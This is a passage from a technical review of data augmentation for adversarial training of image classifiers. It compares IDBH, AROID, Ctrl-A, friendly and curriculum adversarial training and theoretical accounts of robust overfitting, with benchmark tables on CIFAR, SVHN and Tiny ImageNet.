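| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 90.55% → 90.18% | 47.48% → 40.86% |
| | IDBH | 93.70% → 93.92% | 54.56% → 54.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 46.94% → 46.60% | 20.19% → 13.82% |
| | IDBH | 50.91% → 51.21% | 21.29% → 19.22% |

Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack except on Tiny ImageNet, where Li and Spratling lacked the compute to run the full set of attacks. There they used only AutoPGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, so those figures may be somewhat too high.

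A demanding test of IDBH compares its last checkpoint with the baseline's best checkpoint, which early stopping already provides. IDBH wins by 1.8 points on PreAct ResNet-18, where AutoAugment's margin is only half a point. It wins by 0.5 points on the thin network, where none of the other augmentations tested beat the baseline's best checkpoint. The margin on Wide ResNet-34-10 is 0.6 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the baseline's score, so it may be noise. The 2.4-point gain between best checkpoints is more convincing.

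The largest gain, on SVHN, is partly due to a weak baseline that used no augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, IDBH fails the test because its last checkpoint is a point below the baseline's best. The Wide ResNet-34-10 and Tiny ImageNet experiments reused settings from PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 because no computing time was left to tune for them.

Clean accuracy improved in every case. The added variety may make up for the added hardness, which usually lowers clean accuracy. For PreAct ResNet-18, the best checkpoint of the strong version, which is harder, is 0.4 points more robust than the weak version's, but its clean accuracy is one point lower.

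Other training runs gave similar results. In the AROID paper, which shares two authors with the original study, the strong version reached 50.47% on PreAct ResNet-18 and 55.29% on Wide ResNet-34-10. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, Liu (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with IDBH and a different learning-rate schedule. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the last.

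On Wide ResNet-34-10, Li and colleagues found that accuracy with IDBH was 3.0 points higher under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack, close to the baseline's gap of 3.3. The gap was 4.2 points for AutoAugment and 6.8 for CutMix, so IDBH doesn't appear to inflate accuracy under PGD as those two do. IDBH also worked with TRADES, raising PreAct ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.10% to 50.86%, while AutoAugment lowered it to 48.64%.

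### Adding weight averaging and weight perturbation

IDBH changes only the images, so it combines easily with methods that act on the weights. The combinations in this table use the weak version:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack, best → last | Wide ResNet-34-10, AutoAttack, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| IDBH alone (strong) | 50.74% → 49.99% | 55.83% → 54.01% |
| With weight averaging | 51.73% → 49.88% | 57.70% → 54.10% |
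| With adversarial weight perturbation | 52.27% → 52.21% | 57.88% → 57.68% |
| With both | 52.46% → 52.52% | 58.16% → 58.13% |

Weight averaging raises the peak but leaves a late decline, which reaches 3.6 points on the wide network. Weight perturbation almost removes the decline. Adding IDBH to weight perturbation gains a further 1.7 points on PreAct ResNet-18 and 3.8 points on Wide ResNet-34-10. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, by contrast, augmentation made weight perturbation less effective.

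On PreAct ResNet-18, adding weight perturbation to the weak version lowers clean accuracy at the end of training from 85.82% to 83.03%.

Li and Spratling say they created the weak version because the strong one lost considerable robustness at its best checkpoint when combined with weight averaging. Their published averages hardly support this, since the strong version reached 51.49% with weight averaging, only 0.24 points below the weak one, and was 0.9 points ahead at the last checkpoint.

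### Which components matter

To measure Cropshift's contribution, Li and Spratling replaced it with pad-and-crop and tuned the strength of pad-and-crop again. The other layers stayed as they were:

| Crop layer in IDBH, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, best → last | With weight averaging, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 50.15% → 49.25% | 51.14% → 49.40% |
| Cropshift | 50.74% → 49.99% | 51.73% → 49.88% |

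Cropshift accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.5 points that IDBH gains at the best checkpoint. This figure may slightly overstate Cropshift's contribution, because the search chose the other layers to go with it.

Liu argues that the key component is random erasing, which several successful methods share. In Liu's runs with the usual loss and learning-rate schedule, adding only random erasing to flips and crops raised a ResNet-18's last-checkpoint accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.07% to 45.52%. Random erasing therefore reduced robust overfitting, but it didn't improve the best checkpoint, which reached 47.55% with it and 47.88% without it.

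Liu's own method, SimpleAT, combines a smoother learning-rate schedule with a loss based on squared errors. It reached 50.61% under AutoAttack with flips, crops and random erasing, and 51.54% with IDBH, so the other layers of IDBH add nearly a point beyond erasing. Weight averaging raised the IDBH result to 52.30%, and accuracy did not decline late in training. The setting selected for the thin network has no erasing and still beats the baseline by a point, which is further evidence against the view that erasing accounts for most of IDBH's benefit.

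### Limits of a fixed recipe

Li and Spratling narrowed the search by hand, using preliminary experiments and their own judgment, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy may not be the best possible. The compute needed for the search grows in proportion to the number of settings, so trying ten versions of the color-or-shape layer instead of two would take 400 training runs, or about 2,000 GPU hours.

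The finished policy also applies the same range of changes to every image throughout training, whether it is a clear photo of a truck or an ambiguous one of a half-hidden cat. This is the main objection from Li and colleagues. Their method, AROID, adapts the policy to each image and needed only about nine hours to do at least as well on PreAct ResNet-18.

Finally, each new network or dataset may need its own search. This may matter less than the cost suggests, because the strong CIFAR-10 setting works reasonably well elsewhere. Li and colleagues used it without retuning in several other tests, and these are the AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint:

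| Dataset and network | Baseline | AutoAugment | IDBH, strong CIFAR-10 setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer (ViT-B/4) | 46.72% | 47.47% | 49.63% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 24.83% | 25.28% | 26.24% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 27.98% | 29.08% | 29.03% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 66.47% | 67.60% | 69.93% |

IDBH beat the baseline in all four tests. But on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, it was no better than AutoAugment, and its accuracy fell to 26.2% by the end of training. It also slightly lowered robust accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

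### Standing since 2023

When the results appeared in 2023, Li and Spratling described IDBH with weight averaging and weight perturbation as the most robust method that used no extra data. It is still competitive among networks of the same size. As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 doesn't list IDBH. Without extra or generated images, the leaderboard's best ResNet-18, trained with DAJAT, scores 52.48%, and its best Wide ResNet-34-10 scores 58.04%. IDBH's best checkpoints with weight averaging and weight perturbation scored 52.46% and 58.16% on the same two networks.

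Liu reports a higher score for SimpleAT (55.95%) than for IDBH (54.10%) on a Wide ResNet. But the IDBH figure matches the last checkpoint of the IDBH version with weight averaging, and that version's best checkpoint reached 57.70%.

Methods that add generated images have overtaken IDBH. On RobustBench, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images reaches 58.50% robust accuracy, and a much larger network trained with 300 million ranks first with 73.71%.

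IDBH is also missing from some recent comparisons. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) averaged each training method's results over four augmentations: a basic one, Cutout, AutoAugment and AugMix.

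## The view that the balance should be learned for each image during training

Li and colleagues first posted AROID in 2023 and published it in a journal a year later. It replaces the fixed policy of IDBH with a second network that takes each image as input and outputs probabilities for different augmentations. Li and colleagues accept that diversity should be high and hardness balanced, but conjecture that the augmentation needed differs between images and changes for each image during training.

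Both parts of the conjecture are plausible. Erasing a third of a picture may leave most of a large truck visible but cover a small bird completely. Timing could matter because robust overfitting usually begins after the first cut in the learning rate, so strong augmentation has little overfitting to reduce before then.

Similar methods exist for ordinary training. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) tracks how much each image's influence on the network varies, and augments an image more strongly if its influence stays steady. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores each image's difficulty during training, without a policy search. According to the paper, concentrating on difficult images can bias the training distribution, and the method alternates between two kinds of augmentation to avoid overfitting to those images.

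### How AROID chooses an augmentation

The policy network has four output layers, which match the four layers of IDBH: flip, crop, color or shape, and erasing. Each layer gives a probability to every option, where an option is one operation at one strength. The crop layer, for example, has 15 strengths of Cropshift and a sixteenth option that leaves the image unchanged. AROID draws one option from each layer and applies the four in order. Its color-or-shape layer covers the nine operations in IDBH plus Solarize, Posterize (which reduces the number of color levels) and the two translations.

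Three quantities guide the choice. Vulnerability is the extra loss that an attack causes on the augmented image x̂:

$$V(\hat{x}) = L(\theta,\, \hat{x}+\delta,\, y) - L(\theta,\, \hat{x},\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier in training, so Vulnerability changes as the classifier improves. Maximizing it without limit would probably favor augmentations that take images far from the originals. Affinity measures this shift as the extra loss that the augmentation causes on another network:

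$$A(\hat{x}) = L(\varphi,\, \hat{x},\, y) - L(\varphi,\, x,\, y)$$

The weights φ belong to a network that Li and colleagues pretrained on unaugmented images and then froze. A high value here means a large shift, the reverse of the original Affinity measure.

The policy network's reward combines the two:

$$R(\hat{x}) = V(\hat{x}) - \lambda\, A(\hat{x})$$

Li and colleagues call this reward Hardness, but it differs from the hardness ratio. An augmentation scores well only if it makes the image easier to attack without making it too hard to recognize. The setting λ controls the balance, and a larger λ gives milder augmentation.

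Suppose the policy network can choose between a mild crop (A) and the same crop with heavy erasing (B). These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Vulnerability | Affinity | Reward at λ = 0.3 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05 | 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 − 0.75 = 0.85 | 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35 |

A is preferred at λ = 0.3 and B at λ = 0.1, and they tie at 0.2. For Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues lowered λ from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1 as the learning rate fell. With that schedule, the preferred candidate in this example would change from A to B during training.

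The third quantity, Diversity, is a penalty on probabilities outside a set range. For each output layer, it is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{C}\Big[-\sum_{p_i < l} \log p_i \;+\; \sum_{p_j > u} \log p_j\Big]$$

where l and u are the lower and upper limits and C is the number of probabilities that break them. Minimizing this raises probabilities that are too small and lowers those that are too large. For convolutional networks, the limits are 0.9 and 4 times the average probability. With 16 crop options, the average is 6.25%, so the limits are about 5.6% and 25%.

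The sixteen minimums of 5.6% add up to about 90%, so a policy that met all of them could freely distribute only the remaining 10% of the probability. But the penalty is soft, so a policy can fall below the minimums, and the policies that AROID learned were far from uniform.

### Training the two networks in turn

The policy network can't learn by ordinary gradient descent on the reward, because image operations such as Equalize and Posterize have no useful gradient. AROID uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries several choices and makes the better ones more likely. The two networks take turns:

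1. The classifier trains on five batches, using augmentations drawn from the current policy and the usual PGD-10 attack.
2. The policy network draws eight augmentations for each image in a batch, and AROID computes the reward for each one.
3. AROID updates the policy network while the classifier stays fixed.

The main configuration sets the number of batches, K, to 5 and the number of augmentations, T, to 8. With 128 images per batch, this gives about 78 policy updates per epoch on CIFAR-10.

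For a batch of B images, the estimated gradient of the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_i^{(t)}-\bar{R}_i\big)\sum_{j=1}^{4}\nabla \log p_j^{(t)}(x_i)$$

Here R̄ᵢ is the average reward over the T augmentations of image i, and pⱼ is the probability of the option drawn from output layer j. Subtracting the average makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If an image received only candidates A and B from the example, with λ = 0.3, the average reward would be 0.95. A's reward would be 0.10 above the average and B's 0.10 below, so the update would make A's options more likely and B's less likely. AROID then combines this gradient with the gradient of the Diversity penalty.

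AROID's reward counts only the loss added by the attack, whereas the reward in Adversarial AutoAugment was the whole training loss. AROID also uses Affinity to limit how much augmented images can differ from the originals.

### What the learning costs

For PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AROID took 9.51 hours on an A100 GPU, about 2% of the time the IDBH search took. AutoAugment's search took about 5,000 hours on an older P100. Li and colleagues calculate that AROID adds at most 43.6% to the computation of adversarial training when K = 5 and T = 8.

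The slowdown appears to be larger when measured in hours. The 80 runs in the IDBH search averaged 5.2 hours each, which suggests that AROID takes about 84% longer than training with a fixed policy. Updating the policy less often removes much of this extra time. With K = 20 and T = 4, AROID took 6.24 hours and reached 50.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.57% for the main configuration.

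The 9.51 hours also cover only one run. Li and colleagues chose AROID's settings by grid search, and λ usually needs tuning for a new network or dataset. Trying five values of λ with the faster configuration would take about 31 hours, which is still less than a tenth of the time the IDBH search takes.

### Results on CIFAR and Imagenette

AROID had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in every main comparison:

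| Dataset and network | Baseline | Best earlier augmentation | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.21% | 50.47% (IDBH) | 50.57% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 52.26% | 55.29% (IDBH) | 55.91% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer (ViT-B/4) | 46.72% | 49.63% (IDBH) | 51.25% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 24.83% | 26.24% (IDBH) | 26.56% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 27.98% | 29.08% (AutoAugment) | 29.75% |
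| Imagenette, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 66.47% | 70.20% (CutMix) | 71.32% |

AROID also had the highest clean accuracy in all of these settings except Imagenette. Its gains over the baseline are large, but most of its gains over the best earlier augmentation are under one point. The comparison favors AROID, because Li and colleagues tuned λ for each setting but reused IDBH's CIFAR-10 policy. AROID is 0.17 points behind the figure in the original IDBH study on PreAct ResNet-18 and 0.08 points ahead on Wide ResNet-34-10.

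AROID's advantage is clearer at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet-34-10, its robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 5.6 points for the baseline and 1.8 for IDBH. AROID's last checkpoint was 2.7 points above the baseline's best. On CIFAR-100, AROID's last checkpoint was 0.9 points above the baseline's best, while IDBH's was more than a point below it.

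Robust overfitting returned when Li and colleagues doubled the training time to 400 epochs. Accuracy fell from 55.56% to 53.33% by the end of training, even though the policy could keep adapting. With CutMix added to the available operations, accuracy was 56.44% at the best checkpoint and 55.83% at the last. So at this length of training, a wider range of operations reduced overfitting more than adapting the existing ones did.

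AROID also improved robustness in several other tests. With TRADES on PreAct ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.33%, compared with 50.86% for IDBH. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wide ResNet-34-10 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 39.72% with AROID, 38.15% with IDBH and 36.69% with the baseline. Li and colleagues also tested whether it would be better to use the extra computation for a larger network. Two Wide ResNets with over 40% more parameters reached only 52.46% and 52.98% with baseline augmentation.

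Results are less favorable when AROID is combined with methods that act on the weights. This table sets its accuracy beside the figures that Li and Spratling reported for IDBH:

| Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AROID | IDBH |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 55.91% | 55.83% |
| With weight averaging | 56.67% | 57.70% |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 56.98% | 57.88% |
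| With both | 57.03% | 58.16% |

IDBH leads by about a point in all three combinations. The runs come from different studies, so training details may account for some of the difference. It may also arise because Li and Spratling switched to a weaker version of IDBH for these combinations, while AROID's λ may have suited only plain adversarial training.

### Removing each objective

To test the three objectives, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time on PreAct ResNet-18:

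| Version of AROID | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.68% | 50.57% |
| Without Vulnerability | 83.50% | 49.95% |
| Without Affinity | 82.03% | 49.41% |
| Without Diversity | 73.88% | 22.47% |

Without Diversity, the policy network put all its probability on a few options. REINFORCE learns only from the options it samples, so the policy could not return to the others once their probability reached zero. The classifier then trained on a narrow range of altered images.

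The 28-point drop shows that this learning algorithm fails without a safeguard, performing much worse than choosing augmentations at random. It doesn't measure how much variety helps in general. Once Li and colleagues included the Diversity penalty, making it stronger brought no clear benefit.

The other two results are more relevant to hardness. Removing Affinity allows larger shifts from the original images, and clean accuracy falls by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. This fits Li and Spratling's finding that excessive hardness lowers both. Removing Vulnerability keeps the images recognizable and varied, but without the aim of making them easier to attack. Robust accuracy then falls by only 0.6 points, so searching for vulnerable images contributes less than limiting how far they may shift.

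Varying λ produced the same pattern. As λ rose and augmentation became milder, robust accuracy first increased and then decreased on both PreAct ResNet-18 and the Imagenette transformer.

### How the policy changes with time and between images

During training on Wide ResNet-34-10, the augmented images became easier to attack (Vulnerability rose), moved further from the originals (Affinity rose) and grew more varied (the Diversity penalty fell). This gives some support to the idea that a network needs harder augmentation later in training. But the researchers built part of the trend into the method by lowering λ at each cut in the learning rate, which reduces the penalty for a large shift.

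For one randomly chosen image, the policy rarely erased large areas before epoch 100, when the learning rate first fell. Erasing became more common after that. The chances of cropping and flipping fell until about the same point and then stayed nearly constant. Among the color and shape operations, Sharpness became more likely and vertical shear less likely.

Li and colleagues also compared the policies for ten images at epoch 110. The probabilities for erasing differed considerably, even among three pictures of frogs. The policies differed visibly in color and shape operations but only slightly in flips and crops. They generally favored Equalize and Sharpness over Rotate, Solarize and Posterize. Li and colleagues suggest that fixed policies such as IDBH work reasonably well because only some operations need to be adjusted for each image.

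Ten images are a small sample, and finding that policies differ between images doesn't prove that the differences help. A direct test would compare AROID with a policy that changes during training but treats all images alike. The ablations don't include this comparison, so they can't separate the benefit of adapting to each image from the benefit of adapting to the stage of training.

The policy network can also be very small. One with 80,000 parameters gave 50.25% robust accuracy, and one with 270,000 gave 50.57%, the same as one with 11 million. Using a small network reduces the computation AROID needs. The result also suggests that the useful differences between images are fairly simple, because such a small network probably can't recognize much fine detail.

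### Reusing a saved policy

AROID can also run with a policy network that it has already trained. During the first run, it saves a copy of the policy network at every epoch. A new classifier then uses the saved copy for the matching epoch, at roughly the cost of ordinary augmentation. Li and colleagues tested this in three cases:

| Policy learned on | Used to train | Saved policy, AutoAttack | Policy learned during training, AutoAttack |
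|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | The same network on CIFAR-10 | 55.61% | 55.91% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | The same network on CIFAR-100 | 29.67% | 29.75% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | ViT-B/4 on CIFAR-10 | 50.70% | 51.25% |

All three saved policies beat the earlier augmentations in the same setting. This makes AROID more practical, but it weakens the argument that augmentation must adapt to the particular network being trained. A policy learned on ten classes worked almost as well on a hundred, and one learned for a convolutional network lost only half a point on a vision transformer. Much of what the policy network learns therefore seems general, such as a schedule for when to use strong erasing.

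The basic design has also been used for at least one task without adversarial attacks. In *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy network alongside a detector that finds seedlings in photographs with harsh sunlight and shadow. Their reward combines the detector's loss with a penalty for distorting the image's structure, which serves a similar purpose to AROID's Affinity. Average precision rose by 0.9 points to 91.6%, just 0.2 points above the best previous method.

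### Does the policy need to be learned?

The simplest alternative to learning is to choose uniformly at random from the same options. Li and colleagues tested this on PreAct ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 82.50% | 48.21% |
| Uniform choice from AROID's options | 81.00% | 49.18% |
| AutoAugment | 83.27% | 49.20% |
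| IDBH | 84.23% | 50.47% |
| AROID | 84.68% | 50.57% |

Uniform sampling needs no search and is about as robust as AutoAugment, but it lowers clean accuracy below the baseline. AROID gains 1.4 points of robust accuracy and 3.7 points of clean accuracy over uniform sampling, so some way of choosing among the options is clearly useful.

It is less clear that the choice has to depend on the image. IDBH, which uses one distribution for all images, gains 1.3 of the same 1.4 points. The remaining 0.1 is much smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.57 points between runs. On this network, learning the balance saves search time but gives no measurable gain in robustness over a well-tuned fixed policy.

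Results on the vision transformer ViT-B/4 are better evidence for AROID than the main comparison, because neither AROID nor IDBH was adjusted for that network. The policy AROID learned for PreAct ResNet-18 reached 50.70%, while IDBH, which Li and Spratling had tuned for the same small network, reached 49.63%. The difference of about one point could come from adapting to each image, but also from the wider choice of operations or the schedule.

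Li and colleagues acknowledge that AROID can't handle every list of operations. The Diversity penalty pushes every operation's probability up toward a minimum, so harmful operations keep some chance of use. Someone still has to remove the worst ones by hand.

### Random augmentation, variety and forgetting

Learning a policy also costs some variety, because favoring some transformations over others lowers the entropy of the choice. Cho and Chunara, who studied ordinary training, describe a targeted policy with this formula:

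$$P(T_i) = \frac{e^{-\beta L_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\beta L_j}}$$

Lᵢ is the value of the objective for transformation Tᵢ, and β sets how strongly the policy favors lower values. At β = 0, the policy chooses uniformly. For example, if four transformations had objective values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the entropy of the choice would be 2 bits at β = 0 and about 1.4 bits at β = 1.

A policy that depends on the image can avoid part of this loss of variety. Suppose half the images use four transformations equally and the other half use four different ones equally. Each image has 2 bits of variety, but the training set as a whole has 3, the same as if every image used all eight equally. The network is still trained on fewer versions of each image, which matters if it is memorizing individual images.

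Random variety can also hinder training. Two augmented versions of one image can require opposite changes to the weights, so learning from one may undo what the network learned from the other. Cho and Chunara call such versions "evil twins". In their experiment with rotated digits, the network forgot more when the two training angles were further apart. After training at the second angle, its accuracy on digits at the first angle was 98.5% when the angles differed by 10 degrees, 79.7% when they differed by 40, and 53.2% when they differed by 60.

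They also counted how many weights had gradients of opposite sign for the two sets. The share was already 26% when the angles were the same and reached only 34% at 60 degrees, where it leveled off while forgetting kept getting worse, so conflicting gradients explain only part of the pattern. Training on one angle at a time also exaggerates forgetting, because random augmentation normally mixes many versions throughout training.

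Their remedy is to average the current weights with a copy saved some steps earlier, but only for the 80% of weights that have changed most. With random augmentation, this raised average accuracy from 49.45% to 58.38% for models trained on photographs and tested on art, cartoons and sketches. The best targeted method in their comparison reached 57.17%. On a set of digit tests, accuracy rose from 71.84% to 78.92%, just above the best targeted method's 78.76%.

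Cho and Chunara did not test adversarial attacks, but weight averaging also helps in adversarial training. It improved IDBH by 1.9 points on Wide ResNet-34-10 and AROID by only 0.8. This could be because random policies cause more forgetting than learned ones and so benefit more from averaging, but differences between the two studies could also explain the figures.

### Adjusting strength by feedback

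Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, adapt augmentation during ordinary training without a policy network. Their method works like a thermostat, measuring how much the network overfits and changing the strength of augmentation to compensate. Every five epochs, it tests each operation at a range of strengths on 1,000 held-out images and calculates

$$R_i(\gamma) = \frac{\text{accuracy with operation } i \text{ at strength } \gamma}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

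This ratio is Affinity as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first defined it, except that it uses the network being trained instead of a fixed reference. For each operation, the method then finds the strength that lowers the ratio to a common level ξ, and draws strengths from zero up to that limit. If ξ is 0.8, each operation can be strong enough to reduce accuracy to 80% of its normal value. Li and Spratling matched operations for hardness in much the same way, but they did it only once and by hand.

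The common level changes according to the ratio κ of the training loss to the validation loss:

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi + k\,(1-\xi)\,(\kappa - \kappa_{\text{target}})$$

Christensen and colleagues set k to 1 and the target to 2, so the loss on augmented training images should be twice the loss on held-out images. Suppose ξ is 0.8 and κ is 1.5. Then ξ changes by 0.2 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.1 to 0.7, which allows stronger augmentation.

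They compared Ctrl-A, which applies two operations to each image, with TrivialAugment, which applies one. Both used the same list of operations:

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment, clean accuracy | Ctrl-A, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 97.60% | 97.53% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.03% | 84.39% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 98.13% | 98.33% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.74% | 70.55% |
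| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.36% | 72.14% |

The differences are small, and only those on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18 are larger than the combined 95% uncertainty of the two results. Ctrl-A adds only about 10% to training time.

A test that removed Cutout is better evidence for the value of feedback. The usual CIFAR-10 training setup adds a 16-pixel Cutout patch to the other augmentations. When Christensen and colleagues removed it, TrivialAugment's loss ratio fell from about 2 to 0.75, and its test accuracy dropped. Ctrl-A made the remaining operations stronger, and its accuracy hardly changed. After 500 epochs of training without Cutout, Ctrl-A reached 98.20% accuracy, compared with 97.89% for TrivialAugment.

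Ctrl-A supports only part of the argument behind AROID, because it adapts to the stage of training but uses the same distribution of strengths for all images. Christensen and colleagues suggest separate settings for each class as a next step, since rotation matters more for some digits than for others. They did not test against adversarial attacks. An adversarial version would need to measure the losses and the response to each operation on attacked images, so the regular checks would take more computation.

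## The view that hard examples should be softened or left out

Some researchers argue that certain training images are too difficult for a network to learn robustly, and that forcing it to fit them makes it less robust on other images. They propose attacking these images more gently, softening their labels or leaving them out. Their methods don't change the augmentation, but the argument is relevant to it because a hard transformation can make a difficult image even more difficult. MLCAT, by contrast, raises the loss on easy images and doesn't reduce it on difficult ones.

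### Gentler attacks

The first methods of this kind limited attack strength. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons. The network trains on unattacked images in lesson 0, on images attacked with one PGD step in lesson 1, and so on up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. When accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs, the next lesson starts from the best weights so far. Networks tended to lose their resistance to the weaker attacks, so each batch mixes images from all lessons so far. At test time, the network also rounds every color value to 4 bits, or 16 levels, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct images to choose from.

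Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, adjusted the attack to each image. They observed that ten PGD steps can push an image far across the boundary and in among images of another class, so the network has to fit overlapping classes. Their method, friendly adversarial training, runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then stops after τ more steps. If τ is 1 and the third step fools the network, the attack ends after the fourth step instead of the tenth. An image the network keeps classifying correctly receives all ten steps. Difficult images therefore tend to get the weakest attacks, and the average number of steps grows automatically as the network becomes more robust.

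Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain adversarial training on a Wide ResNet-32-10, using figures from a 2019 evaluation by Wang and others for the first two rows:

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
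| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

The curriculum has almost no effect on robust accuracy here and lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Cai and colleagues reported a much larger gain in robust accuracy on a DenseNet-161, from 46.18% to 69.27%, counting an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried. But in their ablation, the curriculum alone reached 41.40%, less than plain adversarial training, and the curriculum with mixed batches reached 1.20%. The gain appeared only when they added rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, so it probably hid the network's weaknesses from the attacks without removing them.

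Friendly training mainly improves clean accuracy. It also makes larger perturbation budgets usable in training, because few images are attacked to the limit. On ResNet-18, plain adversarial training largely failed at budgets above about 15/255. At the usual budget, the friendly version of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 56.61% to 55.98%. The strongest attack is therefore often unnecessary, but these results don't establish that difficult images do harm.

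### Why difficult data hurts a linear model

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their data has two classes, centered at rη and −rη, where η is a fixed vector of length 1. Each point is its class center plus random noise. The data contains several groups with different values of r, and points in groups with a small r are difficult because the classes overlap. They train the classifier on points from one group, l, and test it on all the groups.

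The argument has two steps. First, adversarial training converges to the direction that separates the training points by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the points closest to the boundary, which are the most difficult ones. Second, if the data has many more dimensions than training points, the expected error under attack is

$$R(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_{k} p_k \Pr\big(Z > r_k\, g(r_l) - \epsilon\big)$$

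Here p_k is the share of test points from group k, and Z is a standard normal variable. The attacker can move each point by up to ε. The function g(r_l) measures how well the learned direction matches η. It rises with r_l because a larger r_l makes the difference between the classes clearer relative to the noise. Training on easier points therefore lowers the error on every group.

For example, suppose all test points have r = 3, and g is 0.9 after training on easy points and 0.6 after training on difficult ones. With no attack, the errors are 0.3% and 3.6%. With an attack budget of 1, they are 4.5% and 21.2%, so the gap grows from about 3 points to 17. Liu and colleagues prove that a larger budget widens the gap in this way. (According to the formula, the gap would shrink again at budgets so large that both classifiers nearly always fail.)

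The theorem compares a classifier trained only on difficult points with one trained only on easy points. It doesn't show that removing the difficult points from a mixed training set would help.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A high value makes attacks easier. The bound rises with

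$$\gamma = \sigma_l^2 + h^2 - C$$

where σ_l² is how unpredictable the labels of the training images are, h is how far an attack can shift the network's output on those images, and C is the training error under attack. Difficult images, a larger attack budget and a closer fit all raise the bound. The last of these matches the timing of robust overfitting, which appears as the network fits its training set more closely.

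They also estimated the constant for ResNet-18s trained on either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10. The estimate was 12 times as high for the hard images at a budget of 2/255 and 39 times as high at 8/255. These estimates are upper bounds, so they can't directly confirm a lower bound, but they follow the pattern the theory predicts.

### A toy model of memorization

Lee and colleagues looked at the mixed case, in which a training set contains both normal and hard examples. Their toy model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature. Each feature that is present has random noise around one of these means:

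| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples, in training | Hard examples, at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (one feature) | ηy | Absent | Absent |
| Non-robust (many features) | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorization (one feature) | Absent | ηy | βηy |

In this model, the attacker can shift a feature by up to ε, where βη < ε < η and β lies between 0 and 1. That is enough to reverse the average direction of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one.

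The key assumption is that the memorization feature looks robust during training but is not robust on new images. As partial support, Lee and colleagues report that a network could fit the 5,000 most difficult CIFAR-10 images when trained on them, but classified almost none of them correctly under attack when they were left out of training.

Adding hard examples then lowers robust accuracy as follows:

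1. Under attack, the non-robust features point to the wrong class on average, so adversarial training gives them no weight.
2. With m normal and n hard training examples, the robust feature gets a weight of m/√(m² + n²) and the memorization feature gets n/√(m² + n²). Each added hard example moves weight from the first to the second.
3. Normal test examples have no memorization feature. The classifier has only the robust feature to go on, and as its weight falls, the bias b, a constant that favors one class, decides more of the predictions.
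4. Hard test examples have no robust feature. The memorization feature helps on unattacked examples, but an attack reverses it, so giving it more weight causes more errors.

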